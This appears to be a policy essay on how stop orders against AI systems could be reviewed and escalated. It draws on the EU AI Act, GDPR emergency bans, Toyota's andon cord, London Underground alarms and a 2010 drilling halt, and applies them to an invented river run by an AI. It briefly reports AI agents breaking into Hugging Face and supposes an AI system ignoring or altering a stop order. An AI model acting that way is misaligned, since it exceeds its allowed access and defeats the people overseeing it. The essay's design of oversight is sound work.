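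The company's 15 working days are a maximum, so in principle the authority could demand a fix within a day. But the evaluation has no deadline, and the EU's general law on product checks normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts against it. The authority can skip that wait if the danger is urgent.

If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country. It must promptly notify the Commission and the other member states, describing the risk, the measures and the company's arguments against them. It must also identify which of the four kinds of violation listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* applies: a prohibited practice, a high-risk system that fails its requirements, a shortcoming in the technical standards, or a breach of the transparency rules.

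The Commission and the other national authorities then have three months to object. If nobody does, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other authorities must ensure appropriate restrictions in their own countries. One country's halt can therefore spread across the EU without anyone else approving it. This is reasonable if the other authorities have examined the system, but the rule applies even if they haven't.

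If somebody objects, the European Commission's *Article 81* text gives the Commission six months from the original notification to decide whether the national measure is justified. The Commission must consult the national authority and the company. If it finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system. Otherwise, the country that imposed the measure must withdraw it. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the deadlines shorten to 30 days for objecting and 60 days for deciding. Neither article suspends the national measure in the meantime.

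The Commission's decision is final among regulators, though the EU's courts can review it. The company can argue its case during the consultation, but an objection from the company, a town or a group of residents can't start the Commission's review.

Suppose the four regions on the invented river were EU member states. On March 1, 2028, the Gorge's authority finds that the AI system breaks the rules for high-risk systems and gives the operator the full 15 working days to fix it. The operator does nothing, so on March 22 the authority bans the system in the Gorge and notifies the others. The Uplands has until June 22 to object, and the Commission has until September 22 to decide. The spring floods would end long before the Commission's deadline.

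The same procedure applies when a company has wrongly classed its own system as not high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 80* text, the authority sets a deadline for the company to comply and can restrict the system if the company doesn't.

A high-risk system can also comply with the Act and still be dangerous, as could easily happen with a dam controller. *Article 82* lets an authority require the company to remove the danger. The European Commission must start consulting without undue delay and then decide whether the measure was justified, but it has no fixed deadline for deciding.

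### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on July 24, 2026 and came into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), leaves Articles 79 to 82 unchanged but delays many of the rules that an authority would enforce through them.

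The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including safety components in the water supply, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until the relevant date, an authority can use Article 79 against a prohibited practice, for example, but not against a system for failing the high-risk requirements.

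Systems already in use on those dates are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. If the river's operator were a private company that never significantly changed its system's design, the high-risk rules might never apply to that system.

The Omnibus also puts the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of two groups of AI systems: those whose developer also made the general-purpose model inside them, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. A national authority that suspects a violation in either group has to ask the AI Office to act, and may wait four months to hear whether it will. The first group excludes critical infrastructure, so national authorities would probably keep responsibility for the river's system.

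Article 79 has applied since August 2, 2026. There seems to be no public case of a country using it to restrict an AI system, though the Act doesn't require an authority to publish its notification. The AI Office first used its own powers over general-purpose models on August 29, but only to request information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

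The shorter deadlines may be tested first. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images took effect on December 2, and national authorities share its enforcement with the AI Office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Norway's ban on Meta's advertising

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018, so there is better evidence of how long its disputes take. A company that works across Europe deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main European office. Meta's lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

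Under Article 60 of the GDPR, the lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes under Article 65 to the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months if the subject is complex. If it can't reach that majority, it has another two weeks to decide by a simple majority. The lead authority then has a month to adopt its final decision. The company can keep processing people's data throughout, unless an authority uses a separate emergency power.

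The first of these limits starts only once the lead authority has written a draft, so a case can still take years. In May 2018 the campaign group noyb complained that Meta was forcing people to accept behavioural advertising, which uses what they do online to choose the ads they see. The Board settled the dispute over Ireland's drafts in December 2022. Ireland then fined Meta €390 million and gave it three months to comply, more than four and a half years after the complaints. In April 2023 Meta changed its legal justification from its contract with users to its own "legitimate interests" and kept showing the ads.

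Norway then used the emergency power in Article 66 of the GDPR. This power lets a national authority act immediately in exceptional circumstances, but only in its own territory and for no more than three months. The authority can also ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which is due within two weeks. Norway isn't in the EU, but it applies the GDPR and takes part in the Board without a vote.

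| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 14 | Norway's data protection authority bans Meta from showing behavioural ads to people in Norway on either legal basis |
| August 4 | The ban takes effect |
| August 14 | Fines of one million kroner a day begin, because Meta hasn't complied |
| September 6 | An Oslo court rejects Meta's request to suspend the ban |
| September 26 | Norway asks the Board for an urgent decision covering all the countries that apply the GDPR |
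| October 27 | The Board tells Ireland to impose a ban in all of those countries within two weeks |
| November 3 | Norway's ban expires |
| November 10 | Ireland adopts its final decision |

Facebook and Instagram stayed online in Norway throughout the ban, which still allowed behavioural ads for people who had consented to them. Because the ban halted only one function, it was much easier to justify than blocking both services would have been.

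Even the urgent route took almost four months from Norway's order to Ireland's decision. The Board took 31 days instead of two weeks, partly because under its own rules the two weeks begin only when the file is complete. Norway's ban ran out a week before Ireland acted. That gap mattered little for advertising, but on a river it could let a dangerous system restart while the reviewer was still writing up the decision to keep it off.

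Still, a temporary local halt helped produce a Europe-wide decision in months, when the ordinary route had taken years. Norway's action wasn't the only cause, since on July 4 the EU's Court of Justice had rejected much of Meta's legal argument in a separate case, and on August 1 Meta announced that it intended to start asking for consent. The EU has since adopted a regulation that sets time limits for the investigations themselves, usually 15 months, but it won't apply until 2027.

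### A cord that starts a clock

Toyota settles many disputes about a halt before the halt happens. A worker on the assembly line who notices a problem pulls the andon cord, which lights up a sign that shows the team leader where to go. The line keeps moving in the meantime. If the leader can solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, a second pull cancels the alarm. Otherwise the line stops automatically when the car reaches that point.

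According to Jeffrey Liker's *The Toyota Way*, the leader has about 15 to 30 seconds to respond on a line that makes one car a minute. Stopping at the end of a workstation also lets everyone else finish what they are doing, so nobody leaves a bolt half tightened. Small stocks of cars between sections of the line let the other sections keep working for several minutes when one stops.

The worker doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the line stops unless someone cancels the alarm. A leader who is busy elsewhere can't keep it running by ignoring the call. The leader can still cancel an alarm too readily, but has to come and look at the problem first.

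The river's operator could use the same kind of time limit for a release that hasn't started. Suppose the AI system plans to open the Delta dam's gates in an hour, and the fishing villages' representative objects because boats are out. The operator would have an hour to check the objection, and the gates would stay shut if nobody resolved it by then.

Waiting for a team leader to walk over works on Toyota's line because the car moves only a few metres in half a minute and the faulty part is still there to fix. It works less well at a dam once the gates are open, because water keeps leaving while people talk. It is also a poor fit for an AI agent, which can send hundreds of commands in that time.

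### An alarm that waits for a station

Like the British train alarms described earlier, the London Underground's passenger alarm brakes a train at a platform but not between stations. On the Central line, the emergency brake comes on if any part of the train is at a platform, according to *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). The driver can speak to the passengers in the carriage where someone pulled the handle.

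The Holland Park evacuation began at about 6:35 p.m. on August 25, 2013, when smoke from a faulty motor got into a crowded train leaving the station. A passenger pulled the alarm, and the train stopped after about five metres with its front in the tunnel. Because passengers in that part of the train could have stepped out beside a live rail, the rules required the driver to investigate before opening the doors. If the whole train had still been at the platform, he would have had to open the doors first.

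He asked the passengers what was wrong. They reportedly shouted that there was a fire, but he thought he heard "fight". He then walked back through the train without his radio. The controllers could see on their screens that people were escaping, but they had no way to tell him. For two and a half minutes, passengers saw no staff on the platform.

About 100 seconds after the train stopped, passengers started climbing over the safety barriers between the carriages to reach the platform. The driver opened the doors just under four minutes after it stopped. Nobody reported an injury, although anyone who slipped could have fallen onto the track.

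The alarm had worked, and RAIB judged that passengers were at virtually no risk from fire, but the passengers had no way of knowing that. Once a driver acknowledges an alarm, the words "driver aware" appear beneath the handle, where only people nearby can read them. The driver believed he had spoken to the whole train, but each message had reached only one carriage. On the river, a steward might receive confirmation of a halt while the villages downstream heard nothing and started to evacuate.

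Extra alarms made the driver's job harder. Passengers set off seven in almost three minutes, and he mistook the new ones for the first alarm sounding again. Each time he pressed the talk button, it connected him to the carriage with the newest alarm and cut off any conversation already under way. His training had covered only one alarm at a time. With nine stop-holders, the river's operator should expect several calls at once during a storm, and a new call shouldn't disconnect an earlier one.

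Staff could probably have prevented the episode. Someone at the previous station had called during a change of shift to report a burning smell, and the controllers then had 73 seconds in which they could have told the driver to wait at Holland Park.

RAIB recommended better alarm equipment, better training and a rule that drivers take their radios with them. Ten years later, much the same thing happened at Clapham Common. RAIB's *Report 03/2024* (2024) describes how smoke entered a departing train, an alarm stopped it partly in the tunnel, and about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out. RAIB thought it possible that London Underground hadn't fully applied and retained the lessons of Holland Park.

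### A court lifts a halt and the regulator issues another

A successful appeal against a halt can achieve little, as the dispute over the US Department of the Interior's six-month halt to deepwater drilling shows. The halt began on May 28, 2010, and stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued on June 7. The halt stayed in force until a federal judge in New Orleans blocked it on June 22.

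The judge asked whether the companies were likely to show that the department had acted arbitrarily, and whether they would suffer lasting harm while the case continued. He didn't have to decide whether drilling was safe. The department had relied on a safety report whose summary implied that outside experts had endorsed the six-month halt. The experts had reviewed the report's safety recommendations, but not the halt.

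On the day of the ruling, the Secretary of the Interior announced that he would issue a new order. On July 8, an appeals court refused to reinstate the original halt while the case continued. Four days later, the department withdrew that halt and imposed another. The new order applied to particular kinds of drilling equipment rather than to drilling in more than 500 feet of water, but it stopped essentially the same rigs. The department said it had new evidence about safety and how poorly prepared the industry was to contain another spill. It lifted the second halt on October 12, about seven weeks early.

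The companies had therefore won a gap of 20 days, during which few of them could have risked restarting an expensive rig.

That outcome can be defended. When a court rejects a halt because the regulator justified it badly, the danger may still be real, and the regulator should be able to try again with better reasons. But if the regulator can replace a halt within days, reviewing only its reasons does little to protect the people the halt affects. On the river, the arbiter could require the holder to present new evidence before placing another hold on the same part of the system.

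### What carries over to AI

The biggest obstacle is that these procedures are too slow. Water from the invented Uplands dam reaches the Gorge in four hours, but the Commission's shortest deadline is 60 days. AI systems that act over the internet can do damage even faster. Perez notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to them. Such a system might do all its harm before even a two-week review ended.

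The quickest reviewers in these examples are the least independent. Toyota's team leader and the Underground's driver can respond within seconds because they are already there, but both work for the organisation that wants to keep the line or the train running. The Commission, the Board and the federal court were more independent, but each needed weeks or months. In the river case, someone on the operator's staff could confirm within minutes that a steward's order was genuine and covered the right gates. It would be much harder to find an outsider who could judge within an hour whether the order was justified.

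Slow procedures also depend on the thing under review staying the same. An oil rig is the same rig after six months, but a developer may update an AI model several times in that period. The Commission could then rule on a version that nobody uses any more, and the dispute over the current one would have to start again.

The Board could also take longer to decide about the rest of Europe because Norway's ban affected nobody in Sweden, whereas the river's regions share the same water.

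Some features of these procedures carry over to AI halts. Norway could act first and ask the Board afterwards, so it could protect people without having to persuade the Board first. The AI Act requires the country that imposes a restriction to state its reasons, its duration and the company's objections, which gives a reviewer a starting point. Toyota's cord works because everybody knows in advance what will happen if the team leader doesn't turn up.

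| Procedure | Who may halt | What happens during the dispute | Who reviews, and by when | If nobody decides in time | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 79 and 81 | A national authority, in its own country | The national restriction stays in force | The Commission, within six months of the notification, if someone objects within three (60 and 30 days for prohibited practices) | Without an objection, the restriction counts as justified; the Act doesn't say what follows if the Commission is late | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
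| AI Act, Article 82 | A national authority, if a system complies but is still dangerous | The national measure stays in force | The Commission, with no fixed deadline | The national measure stays in force | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| GDPR, Articles 60 and 65 | The lead authority, through its final decision | The company can carry on | The Board, within one month, or up to two and a half | The company can carry on | The Board, subject to the EU's courts |
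| GDPR, Article 66 | A national authority, in its own territory, for up to three months | The ban stays in force | The Board, within two weeks, if an authority asks | The ban expires | The Board, subject to the EU's courts |
| Toyota's andon cord | Any worker on the line | The line keeps moving to the end of the workstation | The team leader, within the work cycle | The line stops | The team leader |
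| London Underground alarm | Any passenger | The train stops if part of it is at a platform, and otherwise runs to the next station | The driver, with no fixed deadline | A stopped train stays where it is | The driver, under the railway's rules |
| Drilling halt of 2010 | The US Department of the Interior | The halt stayed in force until a judge blocked it | A federal court, with no fixed deadline; it took 15 days | The halt runs until its end date | The courts on each order, but in practice the department, which issued a new one |

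## What escalation path would fit AI stop rights?

An escalation path is a fixed series of reviewers, each with a time limit, who consider a disputed stop order in turn. It usually ends with an arbiter, the person or body whose decision settles the dispute. The difficulty is deciding which halts the arbiter can lift. If nobody else can lift a holder's halt, that holder can keep the system off indefinitely. But an arbiter who can lift any halt controls the system, because the holders can then only delay it.

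A power to delay is sometimes enough. In the example of the invented river, the Plain's steward might stop a release from the Uplands dam for one night and find that the storm has passed by morning. A night's delay helps the Delta's fishers much less, because their channels turn salty over days, but a danger that slow also leaves time for a proper review. The choice is hardest when running the system and halting it could both do serious harm within hours.

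### Between an endless halt and a mere delay

The simplest compromise is to put a time limit on holds. But if each of the river's nine holders can impose a hold of up to 72 hours, they can take turns and stop the system for 27 days without anyone using the right twice. A hold also expires even if the danger hasn't passed.

Another option is to let the holders lift a hold by a large majority. If lifting it takes eight of the nine votes, whoever placed the hold needs one ally to keep it in force. One holder can therefore stop the system for three days, but a longer stop needs a second holder.

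With the error rates assumed earlier, at least one of the other eight holders would independently make the same kind of mistake in only about 8 percent of false halts, so most false halts would end at the first vote. A halt over a real danger that all nine could see would almost always survive the vote. But if only the Delta's steward and representative can see a danger, and one of them has ordered a halt, the other will miss the danger 40 percent of the time and the halt will end. These figures assume that nobody changes anyone's mind, but in practice the holder who ordered the halt has three days to persuade the others by taking them to the channels to taste the water.

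An arbiter could also review holds on limited grounds, as an appeals court does. The arbiter would check whether the holder had the right to order the halt, had some evidence, and chose a halt no larger than the danger required, but not whether the halt was the best decision. This leaves the holder with real discretion. But a steward who mainly wants a new road might pass all three tests, and so might an honest steward whose halt is about to flood a town. The arbiter therefore needs at least one ground based on the outcome, such as the halt being clearly more dangerous than letting the system run.

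Finally, the rules could bar anyone from overriding a few kinds of halt. On the river, these might be halts that protect a person in immediate danger at a dam, and halts of an AI system that has ignored or altered a stop order. Other people must be able to check the facts, or every holder would claim that their own halt qualifies. A diver inspecting the Gorge dam could keep its gates shut until she was out of the water, and then the protection would end. The limit on reservoir levels would still come first, so the operator should schedule dives for dry weeks.

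### Perez's reforms

Perez focuses mostly on making a halt work when several firms control different parts of a system. Before anyone deploys an agentic system, he would require an interruption plan that binds every party whose cooperation is needed to stop it.

A public agency issuing an emergency order to infrastructure suppliers would have to state its reasons, limit disruption to other users, and specify the conditions for resuming the system and who can certify that they have been met. The order would expire after a short period set by statute unless the agency justified it again as necessary. People affected by the order would get prompt review.

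According to Perez, a single agency with this authority would need a way to reach every interruption site, a plan for the order in which to act, and a way to check that each part had stopped. Perez adds that coordination would be even harder if one agency had power over model developers and another over computing suppliers.

His expiry rule solves half of the dilemma, because an agency couldn't keep a system off indefinitely by doing nothing. For the other half, he wants a review like the appeal in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would leave the order in force while the company challenged it. But only one agency gives orders in his plan, so he doesn't need an arbiter between rival holders. On the river, nine holders could make fresh cases for a halt, one after another.

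He would also give more weight to evidence from the organisations that use AI systems. In the EU, if one of them provided credible evidence that a system may need stopping, the national authority would have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision within a set period. These organisations would also report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, instead of telling the provider first.

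### When the reviewer says nothing

Two American proposals from July 2026 have opposite rules for what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown order. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused, and the order would continue because it has no expiry date. The company could also go to the appeals court within 60 days of the order.

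Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a new agency that could open a 72-hour emergency review of a credible, acute threat and then issue a temporary order. To keep any restriction in place, the government would need independent validation of its finding and a written determination within 30 days. Orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines.

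Rasser would also match the remedy to the threat. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a more serious risk might require restricting who can use the model. He argues that this would have given officials in June an option between doing nothing and switching off two models worldwide for 18 days.

By not answering, an official can make sure a system is off under the bill, or on under Rasser's rule. The better rule depends on what the reviewer wants and which mistake would do more damage. If the river's operator employed the reviewer, silence should keep the halt in force, because otherwise the operator could end any halt by not answering.

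Other proposals focus on who can block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator OpenAI proposed in June couldn't block a deployment, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one that failed its tests. Anthropic also wants procedural, judicial and structural safeguards on the agency's rulemaking power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that Congress will have to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off, but he doesn't draft them.

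Even basic research on the subject is at an early stage. A September 2026 proposal on Manifund, a website for funding projects, would map who can actually restrict, suspend or end a deployed AI system. It sought up to $35,000 in funding, and its page listed no bids.

### A path for the river

The path below, like the river it is designed for, is invented. It combines parts of existing procedures, but nobody has tested the combination, and the deadlines are guesses. Every deadline except the one for going to court runs from the moment of the stop order.

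| Step | Deadline | Evidence | The system meanwhile | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Immediate | Proof of who sent the order | The part named in the order stops and goes to its fallback | The gate controllers obey automatically |
| Notice and reasons | 15 minutes | What the holder has seen, and what would end the halt | Halted | The operator calls the holder, and the halt ends after an hour without a reason |
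| Technical check | 2 hours | Readings and logs from the operator and the holder | Halted, unless the order was forged or beyond the holder's right | The halt stands until the joint review |
| Joint review by affected holders | 12 hours | The engineer's findings and the holders' own observations | Halted, but perhaps more narrowly | The halt stands until the arbiter decides |
| Arbiter | 48 hours | The written record, a hearing and, if possible, a visit | Halted | A deputy takes over, and the hold ends at 72 hours |
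| Courts | 30 days to file | The arbiter's record | As the arbiter decided, unless a judge suspends the decision | The arbiter's decision stands |

The holder starts with the smallest halt that would deal with the danger, chosen from a menu that includes stopping one release, one dam or one function. If the chosen part can't stop safely by itself, the software adds whatever has to stop with it. Separate gate controllers check the order's signature. The AI system plays no part in deciding whether the order is valid, which Perez also recommends.

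The holder gives a reason, however modest, within 15 minutes. A duty engineer then has until the two-hour mark to determine whether the danger is plausible and whether a smaller halt would be enough. A levy on water users pays for the engineers, who don't work for the operator or any other holder. An engineer can end a halt only if the order was forged or exceeded the holder's rights, or if the reservoir has reached its safety limit.

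The engineer also works out how long a decision can wait. This may be several days for a faulty gauge in dry weather, or less than an hour if water is rising towards houses. In the second case, the later deadlines have to come sooner.

In the joint review, the holders responsible for the places or equipment at risk meet by telephone. They can agree on a narrower halt or persuade the holder who ordered the halt to release it, but they can't outvote that holder. If at least one of them supports the halt, the people who want it lifted must show the arbiter that it is unjustified. If none does, the holder who ordered it must show the arbiter that the danger is real.

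The supporter must come from outside the holder's region. The Plain and the Delta each have two local holders, while the Uplands and the Gorge have one, so allowing local supporters would give the Plain and the Delta an advantage. The rule makes it harder for the Delta to find a supporter when only its own two holders can taste the salt, but they have a day and a half to measure it and send the arbiter the results.

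The arbiter can lift a hold if the holder had no right to place it, if the danger never existed or has passed, if the halt is clearly more dangerous than letting the system run, or if an earlier decision dealt with the same complaint. If the halt is merely too broad, the arbiter narrows it. The arbiter can extend a hold for up to 14 days at a time, but each extension needs new evidence. The few protected halts stay in force as long as the facts behind them remain true.

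If a hold expires because neither the arbiter nor the deputy responds, the operator must still address the holder's recorded reason before ordering a restart. The courts check whether the arbiter followed the rules, and leave it to reservoir experts to judge how fast a reservoir's water level can safely fall.

Under this path, the arbiter can't lift a hold just because they would have decided differently, so a holder can do more than delay. But the grounds for lifting a hold still leave the arbiter a lot of discretion. The arbiter has to decide what "clearly more dangerous" means in each case, and may overrule the holder.

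### A halt upstream and a town downstream

Suppose a storm will reach the invented river at 6 a.m. on Wednesday. The AI system is lowering the Gorge reservoir by 10 centimetres an hour to protect a town of 6,000 people on the Plain. It has to lower the water another three metres before the storm arrives.

At 6 a.m. on Monday, the Gorge's steward sees cracks in the hillside above the reservoir. A fast drop in the water level can leave the banks waterlogged and unsupported, and forty houses stand on this hillside. The steward halts the release. The dam switches to its fallback, which lets out only as much water as flows in, and the water level stops falling.

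At 8 a.m. the duty engineer reports that the cracks are real, but that the bank would probably hold if the water fell by 7 centimetres an hour. At that speed, lowering the reservoir by three metres takes about 43 hours, so the slower release has to begin by 11 a.m. on Monday. The original release takes 30 hours, so it could resume as late as midnight.

The joint review's usual deadline is 6 p.m., but the best compromise is possible only until 11 a.m., so the engineer moves the deadline to 11 a.m. If the Gorge's steward accepts the slower release by then, the dispute is over, though the people in the forty houses might still want to spend two nights elsewhere.

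If the steward refuses, the arbiter has until midnight to choose between the faster release, which means evacuating forty houses, and a continued halt, which means evacuating the town. The arbiter would probably lift the hold, because moving forty households is much easier than moving 6,000 people. The steward would still have gained 18 hours to empty the houses.

The standard rule on silence would be disastrous here, because if the arbiter and the deputy both failed to answer, the hold would last until Thursday morning, a day after the storm arrived. When the engineer finds that a halt endangers lives, an unanswered hold should therefore end at the last safe moment, which here is midnight. The operator would still have to address the steward's reason by getting everyone out of the forty houses before resuming the release.

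This gives whoever calculates the last safe moment a lot of power. An engineer could end a justified halt by misjudging the bank, or let the town flood by misjudging the storm. Both stewards should be able to see the calculation and have their own experts challenge it, but they may have to trust it if the deadline is short.

### Nine holds in a row

Suppose the farmers' representative thinks that the AI system underestimates evaporation and sends too much of the Plain's water to the Delta. The representative places a 72-hour hold on the Plain dam. When it ends, the Plain's steward places another for the same reason, and then other holders do the same. The developer and the operator probably wouldn't join in, but the six local holders alone could stop the system at that dam for 18 days, which might be long enough to determine who gets water that season.

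Perez's requirement of a fresh case for each renewal would stop the representative from repeating the hold, but it might not stop the steward, who isn't renewing anything. The limit therefore has to apply to the ground for a hold, meaning the danger it concerns and the part of the system it affects, no matter who places it. All holds on the same ground would share one 72-hour clock. Other holders could join the first hold, or take it over if the representative released it early, but they couldn't reset the clock. After 72 hours, only the arbiter could extend the halt, unless somebody produced new evidence.

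The gate controllers can't check whether evidence is new, so a repeated order would still take effect until the technical check. If the other eight holders each repeated the order, they would each extend the halt by up to two hours, for a total of at most 88 hours instead of 27 days. Any holder who repeated an order without new evidence could lose the right to an immediate halt at that dam for a month, during which their orders would take effect only after the engineer had checked them.

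But a ban on repeats can also be abused. A holder friendly to the operator could place a hold over a real danger, present weak evidence and let the arbiter reject it, so that nobody else could raise the danger again. To prevent this, "new" evidence should mean anything the arbiter hasn't seen, even if it existed when the arbiter ruled.

Holders could also cite a different ground every three days, such as evaporation, then a gauge, then a software update. With the error rates assumed earlier, three holders would make independent mistakes in the same month only about once in a thousand years. A third hold in a month is therefore probably due to a real danger, a fault that several holders share, or a campaign. The path could then require two holders for any further hold on that dam until the arbiter had examined all the holds together. Because a danger that only one person could see might go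 unheeded, this requirement should last days at most.

### If somebody captures the arbiter

Adding an arbiter makes the system cheaper to corrupt. Without one, an operator who wants to prevent every halt has to bribe all eight other holders. If a single arbiter can lift holds, the operator may need to bribe only the arbiter.

For the river, three arbiters could instead be drawn by lot from a pool of nine after each hold begins. Someone who had bribed two of the nine would have a one-in-twelve chance of controlling a majority of the panel. Bribing five would raise the chance to about 60 percent. Requiring written reasons would make a corrupt decision easier to spot, though an arbiter who understood hydrology could probably justify one convincingly.

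Rasser expects critics to say that industry or politicians would capture his proposed agency. He replies that the current US arrangement is worse, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the June shutdown without independent validation or a public record. His safeguards include fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, conflict-of-interest rules, several competing evaluators, and public funding instead of industry fees. Congress would also have to reauthorise the agency periodically.

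This is a good argument against leaving things as they were in June, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would work. They also cost money. The US testing centre that Rasser wants to build on has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, about a tenth of what he says its British counterpart spends. A reviewer with so few staff may have to rely on the company's account of its own system, even without bribery.

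### If the harm is faster than the review

Rasser says an agency could review a model in 72 hours, even though developers test their own for months, because an emergency review would only check a specific claim against tests the agency had already done. The US centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, which is some evidence that it could have those results ready. The review would work less well if the developer had replaced the model the night before, because the earlier tests would not cover the new one.

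Halting first and reviewing afterwards helps when the danger comes from the running system. It doesn't help when the halt itself is dangerous, as it was for the town on the Plain, or when an AI agent does all its damage before anyone notices.

For that last problem, Perez would slow down some irreversible actions so that a person has time to step in. For example, a bank might hold a transfer before settling it, or a company might keep deleted files recoverable for a while. He would make exceptions where waiting is dangerous. The river's system could wait ten minutes before any unusually large release, unless a reservoir was close to its limit.

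Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service during a halt, such as enough to keep water supplied. This would make a slow review much easier to tolerate, because a mistaken halt would do less harm each day the arbiter took to decide.

People would have to practise the whole escalation path. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an older campaign proposal, suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. That would test the switches but not the reviewers. A drill on the river would also have to include calling the arbiter at 3 a.m. to check whether anyone answers.

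### If a country refuses a foreign arbiter

Governments may not accept an outsider's decision about an AI system they depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a June 2026 US national security memorandum requiring officials to ensure that no company or adversary can disable AI systems that American forces rely on. A week later, a US government order to Anthropic cut allied governments off from models that some were using to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

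A government that feels this way is unlikely to let a foreign arbiter keep one of its systems off. It may be just as reluctant to let the arbiter restart a system that its own regulator has halted.

Countries might still agree on who establishes the facts. Rasser suggests that allies start by recognising one another's security evaluations, then adopt common tests, and leave the alignment of export controls until much later. If the river's four regions were separate countries, they could accept the same engineer's readings and the same arbiter's findings while each kept control of its own gates. Each country could also pay a deposit, which the arbiter would use to compensate the others if that country ignored a finding.

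In an ordinary dispute over water, a deposit might persuade the Gorge to reopen its gates. It would be much less persuasive on the night of a storm, with forty houses on a cracked hillside. If the Gorge still refused, the Plain would have until Wednesday morning to evacuate the town.
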